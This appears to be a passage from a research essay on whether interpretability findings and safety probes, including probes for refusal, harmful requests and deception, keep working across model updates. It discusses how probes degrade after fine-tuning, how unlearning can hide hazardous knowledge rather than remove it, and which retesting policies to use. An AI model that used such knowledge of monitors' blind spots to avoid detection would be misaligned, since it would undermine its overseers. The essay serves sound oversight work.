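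Reinforcement learning makes the internal changes harder to predict because it rewards a result without specifying how the model should reach it. Its effects vary widely. It left the safety directions in some of Tsatsos's models almost unchanged, but *Beyond Fixed Directions* found a large rotation.

Training on a behaviour doesn't always break the probe that monitors it. Duan found that safety training left refusal probes fairly stable, while training a model to remove personal information did the most damage to privacy probes. Probes for harmful requests failed mainly after safety training and lost only 0.017 AUROC after privacy training. A developer that trains on a monitored behaviour should therefore retest the probe, but shouldn't assume it has failed.

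A finding can also survive training that was meant to make it false. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who looked only at the models' answers could have wrongly concluded that an earlier finding about this knowledge no longer held.

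Developers can select against a finding without training on it. Suppose a team trains ten equally deceptive versions of a model and measures deception in each with a probe whose random errors have a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the team releases the version with the lowest reading, that reading will be about three points too low on average. The team should measure deception again with a test it did not use to choose the version.

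### What a run of successes proves

A finding that has held in several generations seems safe to presume in the next, but a short run of successes proves little. Suppose each new generation has the same chance p of breaking the finding. The chance that it holds in k generations in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

The bound is the highest failure rate that the successes can't rule out. After k successes and no failures, a simple estimate of the chance that the finding fails in the next generation is 1/(k + 2), which assumes that every failure rate was equally likely before any tests.

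| Generations tested, all successful | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Estimated chance that the next one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 20% |
| 5 | 45% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 59 | 5% | 2% |

Even at the pace of Anthropic's four releases in 108 days, 59 releases would take almost six years.

These figures also assume that generations are independent draws from the same distribution. But successive models from one developer share data, code and design choices, and some share weights. If ten releases come from three pretraining runs, and the finding depends only on the pretraining run, the releases provide three independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 26% to 63%.

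The next model may also be of a different kind. Even if a finding has held in ten ordinary language models, that is little evidence that it will hold in the first one a developer converts to diffusion, because the conversion can move a computation to different layers. Trott compares the sampling problem to one in cognitive science, where researchers long drew conclusions about people in general from studies that overrepresented English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. The models that interpretability researchers study may similarly differ from a laboratory's next release.

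Selective publication can make a finding seem to hold in a larger share of models than it does. Suppose a finding holds in 10 of 20 models, and researchers publish 90% of their successes but 20% of their failures. Readers will see nine successes and two failures, an apparent success rate of 82%. Researchers have an honest reason to hold back some failures, because a failed test may mean only that they fitted the tool badly to the new model.

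Some findings will have perfect records by luck. If 40 findings each have an even chance of holding in any new generation, about five will hold in three generations in a row. People are most likely to cite these findings as general.

### Choosing what to test again

Whether to presume that a finding still holds depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If there is a 20% chance that the finding has failed, a reliable test is worthwhile whenever the harm from acting on a false claim would outweigh the effort of testing by more than five to one. A probe that guards against dangerous requests almost certainly needs another test, while a circuit used as a classroom example may not.

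Developers have several policies to choose from:

| Policy | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Test everything again | Grows with the number of findings and releases | New mechanisms that no old test covers |
| Test after fine-tuning, riskiest probes first | A large set of past test results | Models and updates unlike those in the past results |
| Check the operating point after every update | Stored prompts and a new threshold when needed | Harmful prompts that the probe now misses |
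| Attach a model version and scope to each claim | Staff time and fewer general claims | Failures, because it involves no testing |

Retesting every finding is the most thorough policy, but it may take too long. Google DeepMind released its new dictionaries for Gemma 3 about nine months after the model. Repeating many tests also produces false alarms. If each of 100 tests has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a failure, a team should expect about five false alarms even if nothing has changed.

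Duan proposes testing probes by default after any fine-tuning and only spot-checking them after quantisation. A team that can't test every probe at once can use the predictor described earlier to decide which to test first. The full version of the predictor uses details of the update and measurements of the original probe and activations.

To test the predictor on unfamiliar cases, Duan left some results out of its training and measured the rank correlation between its ranking of the probes and the true one. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect order. Duan used simple averages from past results as the baseline.

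| Left out of training | Best simple average | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One whole family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One monitored property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The predictor is useful when a team can't test everything. When a team could check only 30% of the cases, choosing them with the predictor caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. But a simpler version that used little more than the model, property, layer and update had a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the full version, so a team could get most of the benefit from a good record of past failures.

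The predictor's advantage over simple averages is smallest for an unfamiliar model. It also predicts changes in AUROC, which can understate a loss of detection. Probes for high-stakes situations typically lost only 0.014 of AUROC, but the share of those situations they detected at a 1% false-positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points. Duan calls the predictor's role "triage, not certification" and says it must not replace testing.

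The benchmark mostly covers probes run on the prompt. In a smaller test of 12 cases, probes run on the model's response lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for prompt probes. A team that monitors responses would need its own record of failures.

Checking the operating point after every update takes little enough effort to do routinely, and it catches threshold failures that AUROC misses. But the false-positive rate can stay on target while detection collapses, as in the earlier example of a rotated direction, so the team also needs labelled harmful prompts. The check can't run if the new model has a different width, and it doesn't test claims about circuits or algorithms.

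Stating the model version and scope of each claim keeps readers from applying it too widely. Du and colleagues' refusal result could read, "In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding this vector raised refusals of 100 harmless prompts from 0% to 100%." This remains true however later models behave, but it doesn't warn anyone reusing the vector on a successor that it may not work there.

The label is more useful if it also records the presumed cause of the finding and how researchers tested that cause. For the refusal vector, the label might list post-training as the presumed cause and note that no one has yet tested which stage matters. A developer that changes its post-training would then know to test the claim again. For polysemantic neurons, the label could have recorded that superposition was an untested explanation and that the best-known examples came from InceptionV1. Researchers would then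 have had a reason to check the claim again when image classifiers changed architecture.
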